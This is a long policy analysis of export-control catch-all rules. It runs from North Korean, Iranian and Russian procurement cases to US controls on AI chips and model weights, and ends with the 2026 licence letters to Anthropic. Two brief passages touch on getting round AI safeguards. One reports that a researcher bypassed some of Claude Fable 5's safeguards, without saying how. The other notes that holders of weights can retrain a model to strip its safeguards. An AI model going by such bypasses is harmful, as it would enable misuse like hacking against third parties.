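North Korea's Unha-3 rocket contained parts from the United States, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland and China. A UN panel concluded that these parts, with one possible exception, had not broken UN sanctions, according to NK News' *Parts from U.S., UK and SK in North Korean rocket*. A national catch-all for missiles could still have covered them, since it applies to any part whose seller knows that it is for a missile. But the manufacturer of an off-the-shelf component may sell it through several distributors and not know where it ends up.

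North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes advanced despite export controls, and American intelligence sources have put its arsenal at up to 60 warheads, according to Salisbury. The UN Panel of Experts (2013) on North Korea judged that sanctions had not stopped the programmes but had "in all likelihood considerably delayed" them. That judgement covers financial sanctions and arms bans as well as export controls, so it is weak evidence about the effect of catch-alls in particular.

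### Exporters' suspicions and government intelligence

All 30 of the Iran panel's cases depended on intelligence. In all but one, officials stopped the goods in third countries, after the exporters had shipped them. Those exporters had either seen nothing suspicious or ignored what they saw.

The documents did contain some warning signs. Of the 18 recipients that they named and the panel classified, 16 were trading companies, freight forwarders or private individuals rather than factories that might use the goods. But many honest buyers in Iran also used trading companies, partly because sanctions made direct purchases difficult. Iranian buyers also asked for carbon fibre to strengthen concrete, which a careful seller might have questioned because glass fibre is cheaper and more common for that job.

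A tip from an outsider can also start a case. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. These high-speed switches are used in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. Karni's papers named a hospital as the user, though a hospital would normally need only a handful. An anonymous informant told American officials that the switches were going to Pakistan. At the officials' request, the manufacturer disabled the first batch before shipping it, and investigators followed it to Pakistan. The switches were on the American control list but needed no licence for South Africa, so a false destination was enough to avoid the licence requirement.

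Catch-all controls sometimes combine an exporter's information about an order with government intelligence about the buyer. Nilsson explained in 2000 that the Commerce Department issued notices by letter when an exporter asked about a customer, or while officials were reviewing a licence application. British officials checked the supergun order against a list, and a catch-all would at least have given them a reason to look further.

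When an exporter rightly suspects a customer and refuses a sale, the public rarely finds out. If a pump manufacturer declines an order, there is no shipment for a UN panel to inspect. The panel's cases therefore show that exporters missed some suspicious orders, but not how many they refused.

### Licences and refusals

In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the country entries for 2024 add up to 161 authorisations for non-listed items, worth about €263 million. Member states issued 18,549 individual export licences that year, so there was fewer than one such authorisation for every 100 individual licences.

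The figures vary oddly between countries. Czechia issued 48 of the 161, while France's 13 made up more than half of the value. Germany reported none, although it issued 5,924 individual licences, more than any other member state. At least one German exporter probably had a doubtful customer, so officials may have refused the applications, told exporters they needed no licence, or recorded the cases differently.

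The same report's larger figure of €3.2 billion, the value of individual authorisations for "other/non-listed" items, could mislead as a measure of catch-all use. About €2.95 billion of it appears to come from national control measures, mostly in France and Spain, and many such measures are national lists rather than catch-alls.

Refusals would be better evidence of what catch-alls stop. Member states refused 487 exports in 2024, worth about €0.2 billion, but the Commission does not separate listed from unlisted goods. Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 122 to 144, but the Commission does not say how many of either involved catch-alls.

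British figures roughly indicate how long a cautious exporter may wait for a licence. The *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* records 15,464 applications for standard individual licences, of which officials completed 60% within 20 working days. Most were ordinary applications, and catch-all cases may well take longer because officials must investigate the buyer.

The most useful US numbers are the small counts of licence applications in BIS's rule-making. These counts leave out refusals and abandoned sales. Nilsson gave licence totals only for the whole export control system, and conceded that catch-alls had at times burdened government and industry.

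Low numbers of licences, refusals and prosecutions have at least two explanations. Catch-alls may affect few sales, or they may stop many sales before anyone applies. All three counts would be zero if a rule deterred every sale it was meant to stop, but also if every exporter ignored it.

### What prosecutors had to prove

Exporters are easiest to prosecute when the government has already warned them. In April 2003 the owner of Optronic, a small German company, shipped 22 tonnes of aluminium tube that officials believed North Korea wanted for centrifuge casings. The papers named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer. The alloy was too weak to be on the nuclear suppliers' list, but officials had earlier told the owner that exporting the tubes to North Korea would require a licence. They had the tubes unloaded in Egypt, and in 2004 a court in Stuttgart sentenced the owner to four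 years in prison.

Japan had a similar case in the same month. A Tokyo company, Meishin, sent power-supply units towards North Korea through Thailand after the trade ministry had told it that it needed a licence. Hong Kong officials seized the units, and a Japanese court gave the company's president a suspended sentence. In both cases, prosecutors could show that the exporter had been warned and had then given a false destination, so the defendants could hardly claim that they had not known.

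Without a notice, prosecutors need other evidence of what employees understood. In 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia, an IBM subsidiary, pleaded guilty to 17 counts of selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and was fined $8.5 million. Prosecutors charged that the company had reason to believe the laboratory would use the computers in nuclear weapons work, which the buyer's identity made fairly easy to show. Because the company pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much an exporter must know about a less obvious customer.

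Cases that depend on intelligence can fail for reasons unrelated to the exporter's knowledge. Germany tried the engineer Gotthard Lerch for helping the Khan network supply Libya, but the first trial collapsed in 2006 over evidence that prosecutors had not disclosed. He was convicted at a second trial in 2008 but had already served enough time to go free. In Switzerland, three members of the Tinner family had worked for Khan's network and later helped American intelligence. The Swiss government destroyed many of the files in the case, including weapons designs, and in 2012 prosecutors settled for sentences that sent none of the three back to prison.

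Diplomacy can also end a case. The Iran panel could not connect Shahab Jamili, who received a shipment of bellows (flexible joints used in some centrifuge rotors), with the enrichment programme until American prosecutors indicted him in November 2013. He never stood trial, and the United States dropped the charges in 2016 as part of a prisoner exchange. A Chinese co-defendant, Sihai Cheng, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to nine years in prison for sending American pressure sensors to Iran. Those sensors were on the control list, and employees of the manufacturer's Chinese subsidiary had obtained licences for some of them by naming false buyers.

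These cases are too few and too varied to give a conviction rate, but they suggest that catch-all prosecutions are most likely to succeed against people who have already received a warning, and less likely to succeed against people who merely failed to ask a good question.

### Russia and the list of 50 codes

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested export controls on a much larger scale. Investigators opened captured missiles and drones and found ordinary Western electronics, many of which had never been on a control list. The EU's military catch-all already covered unlisted parts that an exporter knew were for Russian weapons, because the EU had put Russia under an arms embargo in 2014. But a chip manufacturer might sell to a distributor, which sold to a trading company, which sold to a weapons factory, so the people who knew about the weapon were often several sales away from the people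 bound by the European or American rule.

Governments responded by listing goods that Russia wanted for weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), chosen with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, names 50 kinds of goods by their six-digit customs codes, which nearly every country uses. The UK government's *Update to the Common High Priority List* explains that the list includes types of parts recovered from the battlefield, as well as equipment for making and testing such parts. Five of the 50 codes cover computer-controlled machine tools, which officials added to an earlier version of the list.

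Unlike the nuclear suppliers' entry for steel, the list sets no technical threshold. One of its codes covers processors and controllers of almost any speed, from those in a washing machine to those in a server. A buyer therefore cannot avoid the control by ordering a product just below a threshold, and a customs officer can check a declaration without test equipment. The drawback is that a code also covers a huge amount of harmless trade. Governments could accept this for Russia because they already wanted to stop nearly all such sales to it. The United States went further and added 1,224 tariff codes for commercial and industrial goods to its Russia controls, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Sanctions and Export Controls Against Russia and FinCEN Alert*. Many of these were ordinary EAR99 goods.

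In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) used other countries' trade data to estimate Russia's imports of the 50 kinds of goods. The value of these imports fell by more than half and stayed low, although Russia's arms industry needed more of the goods than before. China now supplies about 75%, up from 25–30% before the war. By 2025 Russia was paying China around four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, though, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war.

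This is good evidence that broad controls can make buying harder, but weaker evidence that the list itself did so. Much of the fall came soon after February 2022, before governments had published the shared list, and many Western companies were leaving Russia anyway. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim and warn that the price estimates depend heavily on method. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, and its trading partners have reasons to hide sales. The first edition of the KSE Institute's tracker (2026) also notes that the 2014 controls had mainly targeted the long-term development of Russia's oil and gas industry, so they are a poor baseline for those of 2022.

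Hong Kong replaced Western and allied suppliers as Russia's source of processors and certain other chips, which suggests that the chips themselves may still come from those suppliers. Machine tools are the only group of goods that Russia now imports more of than it did before the controls. Ukrainian officials still find Western components in Russian weapons.

For direct sales to Russia, a list has largely replaced the catch-all, so an exporter of a listed processor no longer has to decide whether a Russian customer makes military or civilian goods. Exporters can still lawfully sell the same processor to Turkey or Kazakhstan for ordinary use, but they have to judge whether the buyer will send it on to Russia. The customs code helps them identify which of those orders need closer attention. The United States also widened its military catch-all for Russia to every item under its regulations.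 Governments therefore kept the catch-all and used lists for the sales where asking about the buyer had been least effective.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The 90% figure from the Iran panel is a share of known cases, not of everything Iran tried to buy, and it may be high partly because the lists are working. Suppose Iran places 1,000 orders for listed goods and 1,000 for unlisted ones. Licensing officials refuse 95% of the listed orders, so 50 ship, while all 1,000 unlisted orders ship. If intelligence then catches a tenth of all shipments, it will find 5 listed and 100 unlisted cargoes. About 95% of the known cases would be unlisted, even though Iran had tried to buy equal numbers of each.

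The cases also depend on what intelligence agencies were watching and what governments chose to report. In most of the 30 cases, the panel could not find independent evidence linking the goods to a forbidden programme, so a few of the stopped shipments may have been meant for permitted uses. Governments could take a long time to report a case, and the one that stopped the inverters waited a year. Several states told the panel that they had detected fewer attempts since mid-2013, but the panel could not confirm this. The Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports "Drastic" Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* describes a later drop in reports. Iran may have bought less during the nuclear negotiations, but governments also had a diplomatic reason not to report cases.

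New public evidence may be harder to get. The UN panel on North Korea ended in April 2024 after Russia blocked its renewal, and 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) predicted that Russian and Chinese violations would grow and no longer be reported to the Security Council. On Iran, Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council, describes a dispute over whether the sanctions committee and its panel of experts still exist. Britain, France and Germany say the return of UN sanctions restored both, but other members reject this.

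### Stopping sales or shifting blame?

Defenders of catch-alls can cite the Dutch steel tubes, a sale that officials had doubts about but no clear power to stop. By 2013, governments were stopping shipments to Iran that no list covered. Even an occasional seizure forces a buyer to use more intermediaries, pay more and wait longer. Salisbury adds that licence applications can reveal what a weapons programme lacks and how its agents ship goods, and that even mature programmes still need imports. If a catch-all delays an enrichment plant by a year, a few hundred licence applications are a very small burden by comparison.

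Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to the role given to exporters. In the Iran cases, governments had the information and stopped the shipments, yet the law also expects private companies to recognise the buyer. The panel thought that officials found this increasingly difficult, even with intelligence reports. A distributor relying on online searches seems unlikely to do better. When a part turns up in a missile, a government can point to the warning signs the seller missed, which draws attention away from any information its own agencies had and did not share.

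The burden of screening buyers can also grow as control lists shrink. Shaw, in *WMD Nonproliferation*, described how American reforms around 2010 removed controls on less sensitive goods but left exporters responsible for screening the buyers of all their goods. A company selling brake pads, for example, has simpler product rules to follow but must be more careful about its customers. Shaw saw advantages in this, since training staff to screen customers would also teach them how weapons programmes buy goods. A free combined list of restricted parties made screening easier, but larger exporters still paid for specialised software.

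The evidence for the government's power to stop a sale is much stronger than the evidence for the exporter's duty to detect one. A rule that applied only after a government notice would probably have covered most of the successful cases described here. It would miss any sales that exporters now decline or report on their own initiative, and there could be many of these. The EU could begin to measure them, because its exporters must notify the authorities when they are aware of a forbidden use, but none of the 19 datasets the European Commission published for 2024 includes the number of those notifications.

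## Chips and supercomputers: end-use rules for AI hardware since 2022

AI software is even harder to put on a control list than pumps and valves. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop, because people use it to make many specialised tools. American companies publish much of this software free online, partly to attract outside programmers and sell related products, so an export control would mainly have cut American researchers off from work that continued elsewhere. Flynn proposed leaving it uncontrolled and applying narrow end-use and end-user controls to software built for one application, trained algorithms, militarily sensitive data and chips.

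The proposal assumed that each trained system could do only one narrow task, so its purpose would be fairly clear from the product. That was reasonable in early 2020, but a current model can write software, translate and plan, which makes its purpose harder to infer.

Flynn worried that broad controls on chips would push China to make its own. By Flynn's account, export controls kept Intel's Xeon processors out of the TaihuLight supercomputer, and China used a local design instead. The machine was then the world's fastest for two years. Flynn wanted to control chipmaking equipment first, because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had about 94% of that market. The United States could then keep selling most chips and refuse them only to dangerous users.

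### A chip threshold and a supercomputer rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted the equipment, the chips and some of their uses all at once. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified not relying on the existing catch-alls on the grounds that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard for a seller to tell which goods are for a forbidden use.

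The new list entry for chips had two conditions, and a chip that met both needed a licence for China:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with.

The first condition matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results.

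Chips below the threshold could still need a licence under a new end-use control, section 744.23 of the EAR. The control applied if the exporter knew that a chip or computer was for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 in single precision (32-bit numbers), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

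The supercomputer clause covered chips and computers in several list entries, including some of the most lightly controlled. One of these entries is for microprocessors with a clock speed above 25 megahertz, which includes practically every modern processor. The clause did not cover EAR99 goods, such as an ordinary cooling pump for a supercomputer. It covered many foreign-made chips whose makers had used certain American technology or software. Building, installing and repairing a supercomputer counted as forbidden uses, and BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

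Section 744.23 also covers chip factories, and for these BIS changed the usual knowledge test. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is for making chips at a Chinese factory that produces advanced ones. If it does not know what kind of chips the factory makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. Companies complained that requiring a licence because an exporter lacks knowledge was unprecedented, but BIS (2023) cited a missile rule that was about 19 years old and its 2014 controls on Russian oil exploration.

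BIS expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the new entries for chips and computers, and only 5 from section 744.23. Exporters often don't apply when they expect a refusal, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because BIS also planned to refuse most applications for the listed chips. BIS seems to have expected nearly all of the controls' effect to come from the threshold.

### Staying under the threshold

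BIS later named its measure of processing speed total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

The American company Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, rates its A100 chip at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The chip's TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% over the limit. It does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value applies. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS does not count them.

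Nvidia cut the speed of the A100's links to other chips without changing its processing speed, and sold the result in China as the A800. It could have made the chip slightly slower instead. It made the H800 from its next chip, the H100, in the same way as the A800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | On the list for China, October 2022 | On the list for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
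| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The H800 had more than three times the processing performance in BIS's threshold, but it needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that also met a threshold for link speed. Its slower links were a handicap, but engineers could partly work around them by arranging the calculation so that the chips exchanged less data. A centrifuge programme makes a similar trade-off when it accepts slightly weaker steel. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

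### Why the supercomputer clause caught so little

The clause covered the A800 and H800 because both belonged in one of the lightly controlled entries it named. An exporter therefore needed a licence if it knew the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer. But Nvidia sold both chips in China until BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023, so the clause can't have stopped much of the trade.

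One reason is the size of the machine that BIS had defined. Nvidia rates the A800 at up to 19.5 trillion double-precision operations a second, so a buyer needed about 5,100 of them in one place to reach 100 petaflops. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could do about 137 petaflops of ordinary single-precision arithmetic, which is also under the limit. (Nvidia's chips have a faster mode that rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. Counting that mode would put the cluster well over 200 petaflops, and the definition does not settle whether it counts.)

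AI developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and at 16 bits the same cluster could do about 2,000 petaflops. The test measured high-precision arithmetic, so it was the wrong test for dangerous AI training. High-precision arithmetic matters more for simulating nuclear explosions and missiles, which were among BIS's stated concerns.

The control also applied only if the exporter knew about the supercomputer. Chip companies often sell to server makers and distributors, who then sell to the data centre. One company told BIS that a Chinese buyer could install a system below the limit and quietly add other suppliers' parts later, so a statement signed at the sale would soon be out of date. It asked for a published list of known supercomputer sites. BIS replied that it would keep adding such sites to the Entity List, and that exporters had to assess the information they received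 in the normal course of business. It did not expect them to get a statement from every computer user in China. This sensibly limited the burden on exporters, but a seller whose customer told it little could usually ship. A separate provision covered factories when the exporter did not know what they made, but the supercomputer clause had no equivalent.

Companies also worried that the clause was too broad. One pointed out that it could cover a standard laptop if somebody "used" it in a supercomputer. Another asked about standalone data storage, and BIS contradicted itself in reply, first saying that such equipment was not a component of a computer and then treating it as one under the clause. Cautious companies therefore could not be sure what the clause covered, while those that asked few questions could easily comply.

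### The 2023 thresholds and the H20

BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 after learning that chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training AI models. A TPP of 4,800 alone now brought a chip under the controls, so the A800 and H800 needed licences whatever their intended use.

BIS also expected companies to sell more, smaller chips, so it added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its performance density was at least 5.92. Suppose a manufacturer cuts the design of an A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,664, but the density is still about 6.0, so the control applies. Cutting it into four gives chips with a TPP of 1,248, which is too low for the control to apply, but the buyer then has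 to connect four times as many chips.

A lower tier covered somewhat weaker chips, which exporters could often send to China without a licence if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. Chips for gaming computers faced looser rules if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres. This condition brings intended use into the control list, but it concerns the maker's intentions rather than the buyer's. BIS can check the maker's intentions against product brochures.

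Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier started for a chip of its density. The H20 calculated much more slowly than the H800 but had fast memory, which helps with running trained models.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The supercomputer rule now stopped a redesigned chip because of a government notice, not because of anything Nvidia knew about a customer. Since the notice covered every sale to China, it worked more like a new threshold, which BIS could set by letter without first amending the published list.

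### Making foundries prove what they are making

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It may not know a chip's TPP, because its contract can forbid it to analyse the design file, and the file doesn't always make performance clear. BIS (2025) described buyers who hid behind shell companies or misstated what their chips could do. A customer could also order low-performance chips and have another firm package several into one powerful processor.

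Under a red flag BIS introduced in 2023, foundries were supposed to ask questions if a product had more than 50 billion transistors and a type of fast memory common in AI chips. But some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, and the red flag didn't help foundries identify those.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. It now presumed that any logic chip made with roughly the last decade's manufacturing methods (the 16/14-nanometre generation or later) was an advanced chip for data centres. The foundry needed a licence unless it could rebut this in one of three ways:

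- **The designer.** BIS had approved the company that designed the chip, or the designer qualified for temporary treatment.
- **The foundry's own packaging.** The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and other countries under US arms embargo, and attested that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packaging company.** One of 24 firms on a BIS list packaged the chip and gave the same attestation.

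The transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for products without the fast memory.

This solves the problem of proof that weakens most catch-alls. BIS doesn't have to show what the foundry thought about its customer, because doubt now counts against the sale. The foundry can also respond with facts it can observe, such as the manufacturing process and the transistor count. The approach is practical because only a few foundries in the world can make advanced chips, so BIS can deal with each of them. It would not work for maraging steel, which many distributors sell.

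New designers bear much of the burden. BIS's initial list of approved designers had 33 names, nearly all of them large companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Sony. Designers headquartered in Taiwan and many allied countries could continue without approval until 13 April 2026 if the foundry reported on them every quarter. After that date, they could do so only if they applied for approval, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the whole rule to add 375 licence applications a year.

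### Sales to China with customer checks

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for China itself. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The TPP limit is more than four times the one BIS set in 2022. It is only just above the MI325X's score of about 20,900, so the government appears to have chosen the products first and then set the limits to fit them.

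These chips still need a licence, and the exporter must meet conditions on supply, customers and use to get a case-by-case review. A company's exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that model for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders.

The conditions on use draw on the catch-all controls. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or WMD purposes, and that no military user will get remote access to them. The exporter must also describe how the buyer screens its customers, and list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not listed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

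The exporter has to certify the end use before it can ship, which an ordinary catch-all does not require. A false certificate is much easier to prosecute than a failure to recognise a warning sign. But the exporter gets most of its information from the buyer, which has an incentive to give reassuring answers.

BIS required stricter checks on the chips than on their users. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. No independent party has to check the buyer's list of remote users, although BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of the certification. There is no test for whether a cloud customer works for the Chinese army that is comparable to a laboratory's quick measurement of memory speed.

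### Chinese companies' data centres abroad

The January 2026 rule treats exports to a Chinese company differently depending on where the chips will be used. BIS reviews an application to send H200s to the company's data centre in Shanghai case by case, but presumes that it should refuse if the data centre is in Malaysia.

It is less clear whether the Malaysian sale needs a licence at all, and such sales have been disputed in 2026. In October 2023 BIS extended section 744.23 to advanced chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even in countries where other buyers needed no licence. It had seen reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. But in the February 2025 version, in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, this clause lists only the lower tier of chips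 and certain memory, not the most powerful chips.

BIS probably left the most powerful chips out of the clause because its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 had just introduced a worldwide licence requirement for them. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule. An exporter could now argue that no enforceable rule covers an H200 for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, since a policy of refusing licence applications does not by itself require anyone to apply.

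BIS's reading fits the purpose of the rule better. Under the exporter's reading, a Chinese subsidiary would need a licence for a weak chip but not for a strong one, which nobody can have intended, and the presumption of denial that BIS kept in January 2026 would apply to little. But exporters face penalties under the text, which is poorly drafted. BIS could amend it briefly, or send "is informed" letters to the few companies that sell such chips. The suspended Affiliates Rule does not settle the point, because it concerned companies on the Entity List, which does not include most Chinese cloud customers.

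### Smuggling and end-use checks

BIS conceded in January 2025 that its chip controls, though effective, had "not entirely prevented" diversion to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show how well the controls are working, though the amount smuggled is probably not trivial.

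Criminal cases give firmer evidence of how smugglers work. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers had falsified shipping papers, and in a related case workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. These chips were already on the control list, so the thresholds were not at fault. As with Asher Karni's spark gaps, a false description of the goods or the buyer was enough to get them shipped.

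At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. These accounts are compatible, because a chip maker may sell lawfully to a server company whose customer then sells to a smuggler, and general awareness of smuggling is not knowledge about a particular sale. But that awareness makes it harder for Nvidia to dismiss the next red flag as a misunderstanding.

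BIS can send officials to check whether chips are where the buyer said they would be, but it has very few people to do this. Grunewald and Fist found that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with many of the data centres and trading companies that matter most. More officers would help with missing servers, but much less with a buyer that keeps the servers at the declared address and lets somebody else use them, because an inspector can't tell from looking at the racks who is training a model on them.

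## AI models: a threshold on weights, then a licence letter to one company

Smugglers of AI chips have to get servers past customs, but a trained model is only a very large file. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, copy it, and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. Most customers never hold the weights, because they use the model by sending questions over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents.

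The United States has tried to control model weights through a list entry with a numerical threshold, but it never enforced the entry. It used a catch-all control for this kind of remote access, in a letter to a single company.

### A threshold for weights

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the American control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training took 10<sup>26</sup> or more arithmetic operations. The total included later fine-tuning but not the collection of training data. DeepSeek's cluster of H800 chips, working on 16-bit numbers, would need 19 months at full speed to reach the threshold, and real training runs are much slower.

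BIS called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. Models trained with more computation tend to perform better, and developers decide how much to use before they start, so they know early on whether the entry will apply. BIS set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> partly because models below it were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts also expected models trained at that level to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

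Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 allies, and exempted many of those exports if the recipient met security conditions. It would have presumed refusal for all other countries. That was strict, but an extra chip gives a country only that chip's computing power, whereas a terrorist group that obtained a copy of the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass them on.

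Because the entry used a compute threshold, a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could have sent it abroad without a licence, unless a catch-all applied. Better training methods make this easier every year. BIS said it would consider other measures of capability as they appeared.

BIS did let the threshold rise as open-weight models (ones whose weights anybody can download) improved. The entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If that model was as good as a closed model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, closed models below that figure would have needed no licence. This made sense, because nobody needs to steal a closed model when a better one is free. But while a steel exporter can test its product with a machine, AI exporters would have had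 to estimate the figure from benchmark scores, and two honest companies could have reached different answers.

The entry excluded open-weight models of any size. At the time, BIS knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and judged that the benefits of publishing weights, including those to safety researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks.

The rule also did not cover two things that became important in 2026. It put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, and it exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries, who would otherwise have needed a licence to work with the weights.

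### An entry that stayed on the books

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

After the announcement, BIS took another 18 months to remove the regulation. It sent a replacement to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reported that the old rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the middle of the year.

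BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule that mainly concerns data centres, and wrote there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". BIS removed entry 4E091, which covered model weights, on 19 November but kept a few other parts of the old rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In June 2026, the entry was therefore still part of American law, although BIS had promised not to use it.

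### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, says they had similar technical foundations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including limits on sensitive questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and gave only trusted partners access to Claude Mythos 5. Within days, another company told officials that a researcher had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which might let attackers use the model for hacking.

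At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. With few exceptions, anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident is a "foreign person", as is any organisation incorporated abroad.

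The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check which customers were American. A payment card or an internet address gives at best a rough idea of where a customer is, and neither reveals citizenship. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one affected customer, a company in San Jose, California, that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of Legion LegalTech's programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June the company sued the federal government in Washington, DC.

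Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not change the controls on Fable 5. The government had therefore released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, but only to organisations it had chosen. By this point officials seem to have been relying more on who the users were than on the model's safeguards.

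On 30 June the administration lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). S&P Global later called the reversal partial, so some conditions may have remained.

The letter went much further than the Diffusion Rule would have. Even if BIS had enforced entry 4E091, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers online and employing foreign engineers.

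| | Entry 4E091, January 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Companies covered | All | Anthropic |
| Foreign customers using the model online | No new restrictions | Licence required |
| Foreign employees in the United States | Exempt at American and many allied companies | Licence required |
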